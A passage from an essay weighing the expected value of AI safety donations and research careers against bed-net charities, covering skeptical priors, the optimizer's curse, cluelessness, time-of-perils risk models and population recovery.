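| 10⁴⁰ (existential risk) | 2 | 225 | 3 × 10³⁴ |

(The log-normal figures are medians. Converting them to averages, which expected value requires, less than doubles them and leaves their order unchanged.)

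The third row is closest to Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, in which AI safety is 4,000 times better than nets. An option that looks about 1,800 times better than nets falls below them with the log-normal prior but stays well above them with the Pareto prior. In the last row, even after adjustment with the skeptical prior, existential risk stays about 40 times ahead of nets because the starting estimate is so large. If the log-normal prior is three times as wide, the 225 becomes 2.5 × 10¹⁴.

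Dickens leans toward the log-normal prior, partly because even a much thinner-tailed Pareto prior implies that a dollar to AI safety does as much good as $94 quadrillion to GiveDirectly. He admits that this isn't great reasoning. He is rejecting a prior because of the conclusion it leads to, when the prior was supposed to help a donor reach one. Carl Shulman commented that a model with a fixed shape can't be updated on evidence that the true shape is different, such as evidence that the Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years. Shulman would mix several priors and adjust their weights as evidence came in. Dickens expected that giving even 10% weight to a Pareto prior would make high estimates much more credible.

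Shulman's point is persuasive for the size of the future, but it doesn't help with the other inputs. We can use geology and astronomy to estimate how many people might someday live, but not to estimate whether $1 billion removes 1% of the risk from AI. A donor could reasonably use a heavy-tailed prior for the number of people at stake and a skeptical one for tractability.

### The optimizer's curse

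Donors usually compare several estimates and choose the option with the highest, which adds a bias even if every estimate is unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this problem its name. Its simplest example has three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate has a typical error of 1 and is as likely to be too high as too low. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a person who picks that option will on average get 0.85 less than estimated.

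The problem gets worse when some estimates are noisier than others. In this invented example, a donor chooses among three grants of equal cost:

- **Grants A and B** each save 10 lives. Each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low.
- **Grant C** saves 6 lives. Its estimate is equally likely to be 6 too high or 6 too low.

Half the time, C's estimate is 12, and the donor picks C because the estimates for A and B never exceed 11. The donor then expects to save 12 lives but saves 6. The rest of the time, the donor picks A or B and overestimates the result by only half a life on average. The donor saves an average of 8 lives per choice, while someone who ignored C would save 10.

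Karnofsky's formula corrects for this if the donor knows how large the errors are. With his prior, an estimate with a typical error of one third keeps 90% of its value, and one with a typical error of 3 keeps 10%. The option with the rougher estimate must therefore look nine times as good to rank equally. If all the errors are the same size, every estimate shrinks by the same factor and the order doesn't change. The curse then makes the donor too optimistic but doesn't lead to a worse choice. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* worries about comparisons between causes because the value of AI safety research is much more uncertain than the short-term benefits of cash transfers.

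Donors can't avoid the curse by refusing to calculate. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) explains that a person who compares options informally still chooses the one that looks best, with plenty of room for error and bias. Statisticians can sometimes learn the right discount from the estimates themselves with hierarchical Bayesian analysis. Smith and Winkler used this method, and the statistician Andrew Gelman writes in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that he co-wrote a paper using it a year later. The method works best when analysts can check many past estimates against results, and AI safety has few results to check.

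The curse is weaker when the options' true values are far apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction with new figures for three evenly spaced options. If each option is one unit better than the next, a person picks the best one 73% of the time, and the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.54 units on average, more than double the 0.22 in the original paper. If the options are three units apart, the person picks the best one 98% of the time and the average shortfall drops to 0.07. So if AI safety research is thousands of times better than nets, errors of a factor of ten won't change which one looks better.

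That defense assumes that very large errors are rare. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* analyzes selection for a high score that combines true value with error. It finds that selecting as hard as possible is safe if the error has light tails, but not if it has heavy tails. An estimate that multiplies five or six guesses probably has heavy-tailed errors, since three guesses that are each ten times too high make the product a thousand times too high.

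The curse also applies less to the estimate of baseline risk than to estimates for individual grants. Several people worried about AI for their own reasons before anyone ranked it against other causes, so it isn't on the list only because someone picked the highest of many noisy estimates. A funder who chooses among a hundred AI safety proposals does select that way.

### Help or harm

With a prior centered on zero, these corrections shrink a good project's value but never make it negative. Safety work could also raise the risk. If a project helps with probability *p* and otherwise does an equal amount of harm, the share of its apparent benefit that remains is:

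***p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1**

If the work has a 70% chance of helping and a 30% chance of doing equal harm, its expected value is 40% of the naive value. With an even split, the expected value is zero. If the harm would be twice as large as the help, the 70/30 split gives 10% of the naive value.

The default settings in Rethink Priorities' model for comparing causes give a small project on AI misalignment a 96.4% chance of having no effect. If it has an effect, there is a 70% chance that the effect is good. If good and bad effects are equally large, the project is worth 1.4% as much as one sure to succeed.

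Many people in the field believe that some past safety work sped up AI development. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Safety researchers helped develop the method, and companies used it to turn language models into products such as ChatGPT. Critics say this made AI easier to sell, attracted investment and left less time to solve harder safety problems. They also worry that work on today's models takes researchers away from problems that only much more capable systems will pose.

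Defenders reply that companies had a strong commercial reason to find such a method anyway, so safety researchers probably brought it forward only slightly. The method also made models better at following instructions, which is one aim of safety research. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can observe how AI would have developed without the method. But it doesn't apply equally to all safety work, and a donor can favor projects with little commercial use, such as theoretical research, which some of the critics recommend.

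How much the sign matters depends on who counts. If only people now alive count, and Greaves and MacAskill's figure describes what happens when the work helps, a 70/30 split raises the cost per life from $12,500 to $31,250. That makes a weak case weaker. With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, the donor with $10,000 goes from 10,000 expected lives to 4,000, which is still far more than the 2.5 from nets. AI work stays ahead as long as the chance of helping is above 50.0125%. (The philosopher David Thorstad has models in which the payoff itself is far smaller.)

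The large payoff that makes this test seem easy to pass also makes the estimate very sensitive to small changes in the probability. At 50.01%, the AI donation saves 2 lives in expectation, and at 49.99% it loses 2. A donor who is confident of 70% doesn't have this problem, but one who thinks the chance is "somewhere around half" can't tell whether the donation is much better than nets or does enormous harm.

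### Cluelessness

Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), distinguishes a simple kind from a complex one. In the simple kind, an act such as holding a door for a stranger might change who is born centuries from now, but we have no more reason to expect a tyrant than a saint. Greaves sees little problem with treating such possibilities as canceling out. In the complex kind, we have specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects, and no clear way to weigh them. For example, a safety researcher who joins an AI company might prevent an accident, or might help the company move faster and look more trustworthy than it is.

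One response is to use imprecise probabilities, which represent a person's belief with a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Suppose the donor thinks the chance that AI work helps is between 45% and 70%, with no view about where in the range it falls. The expected effect of the $10,000 then ranges from 1,000 lives lost to 4,000 lives saved. Under a common rule called maximality, an option is permissible unless some other option does better at every probability in the range. Nets do better at 45% and AI work does better at 70%, so the donor may choose either.

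Doubts about the estimates don't by themselves favor global health, whose long-run effects are also uncertain. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes nets, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. Nets affect population, economic growth and the use of resources, and nobody knows whether the long-run results are good or bad. If 10¹⁴ future lives are at stake and $10,000 of nets changes the chance of extinction by one in 10¹³, the nets gain or lose 10 future lives in expectation, four times as many as they save directly. Mogensen concludes that a person who has imprecise probabilities, follows maximality and cares equally about everyone can't say that the nets are better than the wishes.

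Most people will find this very hard to believe. One way to avoid the conclusion is to reject imprecise probabilities. Gregory Lewis's *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (2023) treats these beliefs as ordinary probabilities with little resilience, meaning that more thought or evidence would probably move them a lot. On this view, a person who has to choose now should still use a best guess, even though it may soon change. A range that happens to include 50% is also suspicious. A range of 51% to 70% is almost as wide but clearly favors AI work, so the person needs a reason for putting the lower end where it is. Still, picking 57% as a best guess won't make a person any surer whether 45% is too pessimistic.

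### Setting aside what nobody can judge

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), by Sylvester Kollin, Jesse Clifton and colleagues, proposes a different response, called bracketing, in which people set aside the effects they are clueless about and decide based on the rest. In Mogensen's example, the donor would set aside effects on the distant future and choose nets because they help children now. Clifton presents this as a separate theory of how to choose, since a person who follows it no longer tries to maximize total expected value.

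The rule would give donors a principled reason to prefer global health, but Clifton isn't fully convinced by it. Its advice can change depending on how the effects are grouped, and it can rank options in a circle. It also doesn't satisfactorily explain when to gather information, which matters because a donor who always sets aside a difficult subject may never learn enough to stop being clueless about it.

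Another objection, from a commenter on *Bracketing Cluelessness*, is that setting aside the far future doesn't set aside AI risk, because AI might kill the people who receive the nets, perhaps soon. The reply was that a donor would still have to show that a specific project lowers the risk in expectation and does more for people alive today than the alternatives do. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, such a project wouldn't do more for them, but on a more optimistic estimate of tractability it would.

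The rule has two versions. The bottom-up version considers each person separately, leaves out everyone for whom it is unclear which option is better, and adds up the effects on the rest. The top-down version looks for the largest groups for which the comparison is clear. Suppose a donation will give one of two people 10 units of benefit and take 9 from the other, and nobody can say how likely each person is to be the one who gains. The bottom-up version leaves out both people, but the top-down version can count them as a pair that certainly gains 1. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), a pseudonymous essay, defends the bottom-up version as a person-centered response. That version fits the idea that we owe something to each individual, but it can leave out a benefit that everyone agrees is real.

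*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) considers a person who doesn't know whether the long-run future will contain more good than bad. If this ignorance is strong enough, reducing existential risk becomes less cost-effective than some global health charities. This is because if the expected value of future lives is zero, whether there are 10¹⁴ or 10²⁴ of them, the calculation counts only the deaths of people now alive. With weaker ignorance, the result also depends on how large the future population will be.

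The most important effects may also be ones nobody has thought of. Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the far future and might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, without considering the benefits of science. They answer that people can only act on what they know, and that failing to foresee a possibility is like lacking any other information. This is a good defense against blame, but it gives less help to someone deciding what to do now, who has to put some value on the unknown possibilities and has little basis for choosing that value. Preventing extinction may be safer than most long-term plans, since it leaves later generations able to correct mistakes, but a donor still needs to know which projects prevent it.

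### The evidence behind the two causes

Researchers have measured the main effect of bed nets directly. They gave insecticide-treated nets to randomly chosen communities, and fewer children died there than in communities without nets. We can estimate from such trials how many lives nets save now, but not what nets do to the world in 500 years.

Nothing comparable exists for AI safety grants. The discussion in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* turned up very few public estimates. Sempere published some cost-effectiveness models in 2021. An annual review of AI safety charities, which never included concrete measures of impact, ended the same year. Longview Philanthropy, which advises people who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, makes its own cost-effectiveness estimates. Manifund, a funding platform, was considering public evaluations in September 2025. By April 2026, one of its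 staff had co-written an analysis of YouTube channels about AI safety, and Manifund was not preparing any others.

People who work for funders gave several reasons for this. Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and previously worked at GiveWell, thought that estimates go out of date too quickly. A research method can fall out of fashion within a few years, and an election can ruin the prospects of a group that works with one political party. By contrast, Zabel understood that one malaria study GiveWell relies on took eight years from start to publication. The Manifund staff member pointed out that AI safety is a small field where people share opinions by word of mouth, and that it takes a thick skin to criticize colleagues in public. Large funders also have little to gain from publishing their analyses, since they will have money either way and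 publishing exposes them to criticism.

These reasons explain the lack of evaluations without implying that the work is ineffective, but some of them should still worry a donor. If critics stay silent to protect relationships, the public record will make projects look better than they are. Karnofsky found that the more GiveWell investigated a cost-effectiveness estimate, the more unwarranted optimism it uncovered. AI safety estimates have received much less scrutiny of this kind.

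GiveWell discounts evidence even when it comes from experiments. For deworming programs, it has multiplied the measured benefit by 0.13, because the evidence comes mostly from follow-ups to a single experiment with surprisingly large results. The same multiplier would raise the estimated cost per life saved by AI safety work from $12,500 to about $96,000. There is no particular reason to use 0.13 for AI safety, but it is hard to argue that an estimate based on a guess should be discounted less than one based on an experiment.

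Evaluators can't test extinction directly, but they could learn more by checking the early steps through which a grant is meant to reduce the risk. They could find out whether an AI company adopted a safety method, whether the method still works when other researchers try to defeat it, or whether the people a program trained would have entered the field anyway. Such checks can still mislead. For example, a program might count the former students it has placed in government, although officials may ignore everything they write. But a grant that fails at the early steps can't have lowered the risk in the way its funders intended, so even cheap checks would remove some of the worst overestimates.

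Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, proposed in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* that evaluators estimate what an extra million dollars would do under stated assumptions. Donors who disagree about timelines could then use the same evaluation. The evaluation would also separate disagreements that evidence could settle, such as whether a company uses a method, from those it probably can't, such as whether the far future will be good.

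## How much the long-run future adds

Two people can agree that a project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million and still disagree about its value, because they expect different futures if humanity survives. Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth is about 100,000 times the number of people who have lived so far. If some other danger will probably kill everyone within a few centuries, preventing one extinction can be expected to add far fewer lives than that.

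### A constant risk

Thorstad examines this problem in *High risk, low reward*, starting from a simple model by Toby Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so the expected value of the future is:

***v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r***

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

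Now suppose a project removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and doesn't affect later centuries:

- The project raises the chance of surviving this century by *f* × *r*.
- Survival is worth *v* for this century plus *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r* for the later ones, which adds up to *v* ÷ *r*.
- The project is therefore worth *f* × *r* × *v* ÷ *r*, or ***f* × *v***.

A higher risk makes the project more likely to prevent an extinction, but it also means the survivors can expect less time afterward, and these two effects cancel out. Removing a tenth of the risk is worth a tenth of a century whether the risk is 20% or 2%, and removing all of it is worth only one century.

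If we instead hold fixed how much the project lowers the risk, a higher risk makes the project less valuable. Lowering this century's risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth 50 years if the risk is 0.2% per century, but only half a year if it is 20%. With 10 billion lives per century and a constant 20% risk, survival is worth only 50 billion lives instead of Greaves and MacAskill's 10¹⁴, and their $10,000 donation to AI safety saves 5 lives in expectation instead of 10,000.

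Later centuries might be better than this one or have more people. The table gives Thorstad's results for the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, measured in centuries as valuable as this one. In the three cases shown, a century's value grows in proportion to the number of centuries from now, or to the square or cube of that number. Cubic growth roughly fits a civilization that spreads through space in all directions at a steady speed.

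| Risk per century | No growth | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 60.5 |
| 2% | 0.1 | 5 | 495 | 73,505 |
| 0.2% | 0.1 | 50 | 49,950 | 75 million |

Growth helps much more when the risk is low, because humanity has to survive long enough to benefit from it. Lowering the risk in every future century helps less than one might expect. Without growth, cutting a 20% risk per century by a tenth in every century adds the value of just over half a century.

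### If the danger is temporary

Thorstad concludes that people who consider the present risk high can best defend an enormous payoff by arguing that the danger will soon pass. The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a period the time of perils. Suppose the risk falls from *r* to a lower level *q* from the next century on. Surviving this century is then worth *v* ÷ *q*, so the project is worth:

***f* × *r* × *v* ÷ *q***

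If *f* is 0.1, *r* is 20% and *q* is 0.01%, the project is worth 200 centuries, compared with 0.1 under constant risk. Here, a higher present risk makes the work more valuable, as most people would expect.

The danger also has to end soon. If it lasts *N* centuries, people who survive this one must survive *N* − 1 more before they are safe. The table shows the value, again in centuries, of removing a tenth of this century's 20% risk. The first column of results comes from the formula above, and the rest are Thorstad's.

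| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3 | 0.1 |

If the danger lasts 50 centuries, humanity has about a one in 56,000 chance of reaching safety even if it survives this century, so it hardly matters how good the safe period would be.

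### Reasons to expect safety

Going from 20% to 0.01% requires a 2,000-fold fall in risk. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wise enough to handle its technology, but Thorstad finds little explanation of how wisdom could reduce the risk so far or so fast. If humanity became more united, for example, a country with 5% of the world's people would care about twenty times as many people, which would give it at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction.

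Leopold Aschenbrenner argues on economic grounds that as people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, so they should spend more on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, this spending can eventually drive existential risk toward zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments that the danger is temporary, but objects that the model treats consumption as the source of risk, whereas most pessimists fear new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country would rather let others pay. Some safety technology is also dangerous. For example, a system that can push asteroids away from Earth can also push them toward it.

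Settling other planets would protect humanity from a single asteroid or supervolcano. But Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes over the next century at about one in 10,000, and the total existential risk at one in six. A hostile AI that took over Earth could probably reach Mars too. Settlements many light-years apart might have years to prepare for a threat, but people won't build those for millennia.

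### Safe AI as the end of the danger

Thorstad sets aside the argument that matters most for AI work, that safe advanced AI would itself end the danger. *High risk, low reward* mentions this possibility in a footnote, which describes a single entity taking control of civilization and managing every other risk.

The forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* defends a version of this argument. It distinguishes ongoing risks, such as nuclear war, from risks that come with a transition. If humanity survives the arrival of superintelligent AI, that danger may not return. If it turns out that nobody can build such an AI, the danger never arises.

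Surviving the transition isn't enough to produce the 200 centuries, though. Suppose, for illustration, that AI accounts for half of this century's 20% risk and poses no danger afterward, while the other 10% recurs every century. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 0.2 centuries instead of 0.1. For a much larger payoff, AI would also have to remove nearly all the danger from engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and technologies nobody has invented yet.

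AI might reduce some other threats by detecting outbreaks early, speeding up vaccine design or helping countries verify arms treaties. The same abilities could help attackers, and rival governments with equally capable AI might not be able to stop one another. A single dominant system could prevent that, but whoever controlled it might rule permanently, which could itself be an existential catastrophe. The argument therefore depends on AI being powerful enough to suppress every other threat and on that power being used safely for thousands of years.

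The post's best point is that nobody has to be confident of this. Its author gives a 5% to 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, and says in the comments that this is a subjective judgment. With a 5% chance of the 200-century case and a 95% chance of constant risk, the project is worth about 10 centuries, a hundred times its value if constant risk were certain. The 200-century case contributes more to the total than the constant-risk case unless its probability is below about one in 2,000. Thorstad's objections are good reasons to doubt a safe future, but they don't seem strong enough to justify a probability that low.

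Uncertainty about a constant risk has a similar effect. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, used an extinction risk of 0.1% per year, which leaves less than a one in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng suggested that the true risk is at least ten times lower. Someone who gives 0.1% and 0.01% a 50% chance each should put the chance of surviving 10,000 years at about 18%, almost all of it from the lower rate.

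### Growth and lasting effects

A model that counts in centuries is too coarse for a law that might last five years. Muñoz Morán's report for Rethink Priorities, *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, extends the model by counting in years and allowing the risk, the growth in value and the duration of a project's effect to vary. In one example, the risk is about 20% over the first century and 0.01% per year after that, and civilization can last at most 10,000 years. Halving the risk for the first five years is worth 28.6 years of a world like today's.

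The next table is for a much weaker project, which removes one ten-thousandth of the risk for five years. Results are rounded and measured in years of a world like today's. In the last column, value grows quickly and then levels off.

| Risk over time | No growth | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic | Growth to a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 180 |
| High, then low | 0.009 | 0.9 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
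| Two dangerous periods | 0.007 | 0.7 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
| Gradual decline | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.6 | 203 |

The project is worth about four hours if risk is constant and there is no growth, but 54,600 years if the danger is temporary and value grows cubically. A second dangerous period lowers the value by only about a fifth, so the argument for a large payoff can still hold with some later danger, provided that long safe periods come between.

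The cubic figures warrant more caution because cubic growth requires expansion into space, and Thorstad points out that the value falls significantly if that expansion starts late.

Making a project's effect last longer adds proportionally more value when the effect is short. With a temporary danger and no growth, extending the effect from 5 years to 50 raises the project's value tenfold, from about 3 days to 32, while extending it from 50 years to 500 slightly more than doubles the value. Muñoz Morán suspects that few projects lower the risk for more than 50 years, since political or technological change can undo them, and someone else might have done the same thing a little later. Even if effects are limited to 50 years, the estimates of a project's value range from less than an hour to about 546,000 years.

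### Whether the benefit fades

Some people in effective altruism question a more basic assumption in calculations like Bostrom's, which is that lowering the near-term risk of extinction by one in a million raises the chance of an enormous future by nearly as much. Preventing extinction in 2049 might only delay it until 2050. Most of the probability removed from early extinction could go to futures that are only slightly longer, and almost none to futures with 10⁵² lives.

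Supporters of this argument cite global health as a reason to expect the effects of safety work to fade. As far as anyone can measure, the effects of an ordinary health program shrink over time, and nobody has shown that one makes the world predictably better for more than a few centuries. If the probability a project adds to a future falls exponentially with that future's size, the largest futures contribute essentially nothing to the project's value, even though they contain the most lives.

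The exponential curve is an assumption, and the comparison with health programs has a weakness. A doctor may need only a few minutes to save a baby during a difficult birth, but the baby may live for 80 years. The benefit lasts because death is permanent and because childhood and adulthood are much safer than that birth. Extinction is also permanent, so a short intervention that prevents it could have a very long effect if the period afterward is safe.

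If the remaining risk is a constant 20% per century, people who survive this century have an 11% chance of surviving ten more, so most of the rescued futures are short. At 0.01% per century, the chance is 99.9%. We can't learn which rate is closer to the truth from the measured effects of health programs. But given those measurements, the burden is on anyone who claims a permanent effect to explain what will protect people afterward.

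### Tarsney's break-even rates

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programs would produce 10,000 QALYs, equivalent to saving about 333 people. The alternative is work that slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. He asks how quickly the effects of that work would have to fade for the health spending to be the better choice.

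His estimate of that increase is deliberately low. He assumes that if everyone worked on nothing else for a thousand years, they could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labor, which gives an increase of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. (Greaves and MacAskill's figure for AI safety over the coming century implies one in 100 million for the same money, 500,000 times more.)

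Tarsney counts only benefits that come after those thousand years. They continue until what he calls a nullifying event, after which it no longer matters whether humanity survived the first thousand years. A later catastrophe could destroy civilization anyway. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species could have evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere to take its place. If *p* is the increase in the chance of survival and *r* is now the yearly rate of such events, the benefit for a civilization that stays on Earth at its present size is roughly:

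***p* × (6 billion QALYs per year) ÷ *r***

This equals 10,000 QALYs when *r* is 0.000000012, or about one event every 83 million years. Tarsney considers that very demanding, since the chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth may alone be higher. If people settle the stars at a tenth of the speed of light, with an average of 300 million people around each star, the break-even rate is 0.000135, or one event every 7,400 years. Without space settlement, existential-risk work can still have the higher expected value if the inputs are less cautious. If *p* is one in ten billion and civilization holds 100 times as much value as today, the break-even rate rises to 0.006 per year.

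Nobody knows the true rate, and lower rates again count for more in the average over the possibilities, because in the space model a tenfold fall in the rate can raise the benefit about ten-thousandfold. Tarsney assigns a one in 1,000 chance to space settlement and, if it happens, a one in 1,000 chance to a rate of one in a million or less. Those chances are enough to make existential-risk work at least 47 times better than public health. Adding small chances of faster travel and of stars that power enormous numbers of digital minds raises the factor to 160 billion.

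Here the case begins to depend on the tiny probabilities that many people distrust. The work has to prevent an extinction that would otherwise happen, and then several unlikely things have to go right. Tarsney suggests the combined probability could be 10⁻¹⁸ or less. A reviewer of his paper thought the chance of the digital-minds scenario alone might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney calls that overconfident but admits that the evidence is inconclusive. He thinks the case for longtermism still holds if one accepts expected-value reasoning, though perhaps on a scale of thousands or millions of years rather than billions.

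### Populations that don't recover

The models so far treat extinction as the event with permanent effects. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, question whether it is the only one. If half of humanity died, would the population return to its old size? They compare three accounts of how people decide how many children to have:

- **Social norms:** families aim for a size that their culture considers normal. The survivors don't have extra children to make up the loss, so the population stays 50% lower.
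- **The Barro-Becker model:** the survivors are richer and can afford more children, but their higher wages also make time spent on children more expensive. On Alexandrie and Eden's settings, the population partly recovers from losses below 13%, while larger losses grow over time.
- **The Malthusian model:** natural resources limit the population. The survivors have more resources each, so they have more children until the population recovers.

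Only the Malthusian model supports the usual claim that humanity would recover from anything short of extinction. Economists mostly consider the model a poor description of modern families, who have had fewer children as they have grown richer. It could become relevant again if growth in population or machine labor eventually runs into limits on land or energy.

A gain in population can be permanent, just as a loss can. Alexandrie and Eden imagine spending $5,000 on bed nets to save a life and adding $40,000 of capital so that the extra person doesn't reduce capital per person. In the Barro-Becker model, this permanently raises the population by one part in 8 billion. If 10²⁴ future lives are expected, each $100 spent this way adds about 275 billion lives, over 1,000 times Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for pandemic preparedness. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI safety, a trillion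 lives per $100, is still almost four times higher.

Under the social-norms account, $100 of bed nets would add 2.5 trillion future lives even without the capital, which is more than $100 spent on AI safety would add. A large future multiplies the value of both options equally, so the comparison depends on the cost of saving the life of someone now alive. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, that is $5,000 with nets and $12,500 with AI safety.

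Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking their estimate literally, because it assumes that today's patterns of family life last indefinitely. Cloning or digital minds could break the link between the number of people now and the number in a million years. If people can copy digital minds at will, computing power will probably limit the population, and one more child today will make no lasting difference to its size. Extinction would still matter in that future, so this objection applies least to the largest population estimates, which depend on digital minds.

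### Evidence that could narrow the range

Direct forecasts of the long-run future won't help much. Tarsney knows of no set of forecasts made more than a century ahead that could be checked against results, and the accuracy of expert political forecasts falls toward chance within about five years. Estimates of how often intelligent civilizations arise in the universe span more than 200 orders of magnitude.

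Researchers could learn more about how long protective measures last by studying past arms-control treaties, laboratory safety rules and disease-monitoring programs. They could record when each one weakened or ended, and ask whether another country or organization would soon have introduced something similar. That would test Muñoz Morán's guess of 50 years. The results might not apply to a technology that changes the world as much as advanced AI could, but they would be better than assuming that an effect lasts forever.

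Population records could help test Alexandrie and Eden's models. Historians have evidence that ordinary people's living standards rose after the Black Death, as the Malthusian and Barro-Becker models both predict. Birth rates after more recent wars and epidemics would be better evidence about modern families. For bed nets, the key question is whether parents whose child survives later have fewer children than they otherwise would, since this would cancel some of the long-run gain.

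The later level of risk has the largest effect on the result, and AI surveys rarely cover it. Forecasters could estimate the chance of extinction between 2100 and 2200 in two cases, one where humanity has built superintelligent AI and survived, and one where it has not built it. Nobody could check the estimates for a long time, but people who expect AI to end the danger would have to give a much lower figure in the first case and explain which of the other threats the AI would remove and how.

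## How the comparison with global health comes out

People who agree on how many future lives to count can still disagree about AI safety work, because they differ on how much one more year of research, or one more million dollars, lowers the risk. Few have tried to estimate this and compare the result with a health charity. Marcus Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, writes in *Introducing Rethink Priorities’ Cross-Cause Prioritization Series* that no group like GiveWell compares health charities with animal charities, "let alone against AI risk." Rethink Priorities (2026) estimates that comparisons across causes received 2% of the resources that effective altruists spent in 2025 on setting priorities.

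### One early-career researcher

Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, puts a dollar figure on the work of one more safety researcher. Hazem is a first-year university student who is choosing between AI safety and starting a company to give away the profits. The figure is the amount a person would have to donate to GiveWell's charities to save the same expected number of lives. Hazem chose inputs that were meant to seem cautious even to people who doubt the risk:

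- The chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.75%.
- Each doubling of the total amount of safety research removes 5% of that risk.
- Someone who graduates in May 2029 has about 3.6 working years before human-level AI arrives and the career ends. New researchers produce less than average, so this counts as 1.7 years of average work, out of about 15,000 for the whole field.
- Only 30% of the work counts, because someone equally good might have taken the job.
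- About 90 billion people are at stake. This is roughly the 8 billion now alive plus half of the 165 billion who could expect to be born later if each generation had a 2% chance of dying out for some other reason. (Hazem counts only half because humanity might recover from an AI catastrophe.)

Adding 1.7 researcher-years to 15,000 is about 0.00016 of a doubling, so:

**difference made = 0.75% × 5% × 0.00016 × 30% ≈ 1.8 in 100 million**

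With 90 billion people at stake, the career saves about 1,650 lives in expectation. Hazem raises GiveWell's estimate of the cost of saving a life from $4,000 to $5,400, because AI could soon make some health donations redundant. At that cost, the career is worth about $8.9 million in donations, or $2.5 million for each working year.

Hazem's own total is $13.6 million, and the gap between it and the result from the published inputs is larger than it looks. The total seems to use the unadjusted $4,000 per life, and at that price the inputs give only $6.6 million. Hazem expects a health donation to keep about 74% of its value as AI advances, and dividing $13.6 million by 74% gives $18.4 million, which is the mid-career donation that would match the career, according to the post. One of Hazem's replies mentions 7% per doubling instead of 5%, which would raise the $6.6 million to $9.3 million.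 The rest of the gap is unexplained. According to the post, an effect of 3% per doubling would also cut the yearly figure from $5.1 million to $1 million, but a proportional change would give $3.1 million.

If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the published inputs imply about 147 lives saved, equivalent to $0.8 million in donations. That is about $220,000 a year, which most graduates couldn't donate, though a few in finance or technology could.

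Hazem leaves out the cost of employing the researcher. Suppose it is $200,000 a year, or $720,000 over the career. With 90 billion people at stake, the cost per expected life saved is about $435. With 8 billion, it is about $4,900, which is within the range of $3,000 to $5,500 that Hazem cites for GiveWell's top charities.

The 0.75% was a mistake. Hazem attributed it to the forecasting group Samotsvety, but a member replied in May 2026 that the group's estimate was 25% and that even its least worried forecaster had given more than 0.75%. Hazem doesn't know where the number came from and now endorses the post only as an example of what skeptical assumptions imply. The post is still useful for that, because 0.75% lies between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the specialists' 3%. Using 25% makes every result 33 times as high.

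### What the inputs rest on

To find break-even values, we need an alternative to the career. Suppose, again for illustration, that the graduate could instead give GiveWell's charities $100,000 a year for the same 3.6 years. At $5,400 per life, that would save about 67 lives. The table shows the expected lives saved when one input changes and the others stay at their published values. The last two columns give the value of that input at which the career and the donations would save the same expected number of lives. The lower and higher values for the researcher-years and the share of work that counts are invented.

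| Input | Published value | Lower value | Higher value | Break-even, 90 billion people | Break-even, 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk | 0.75% | 0.38%: 840 lives | 25%: 55,000 lives | 0.03% | 0.34% |
| Risk removed per doubling | 5% | 3%: 990 lives | 10%: 3,300 lives | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Researcher-years | 1.7 | 0.85: 830 lives | 3.4: 3,300 lives | 0.07 | 0.8 |
| Share of work that counts | 30% | 10%: 550 lives | 60%: 3,300 lives | 1.2% | 14% |
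| People at stake | 90 billion | 8 billion: 150 lives | 228 billion: 4,200 lives | 3.6 billion | – |

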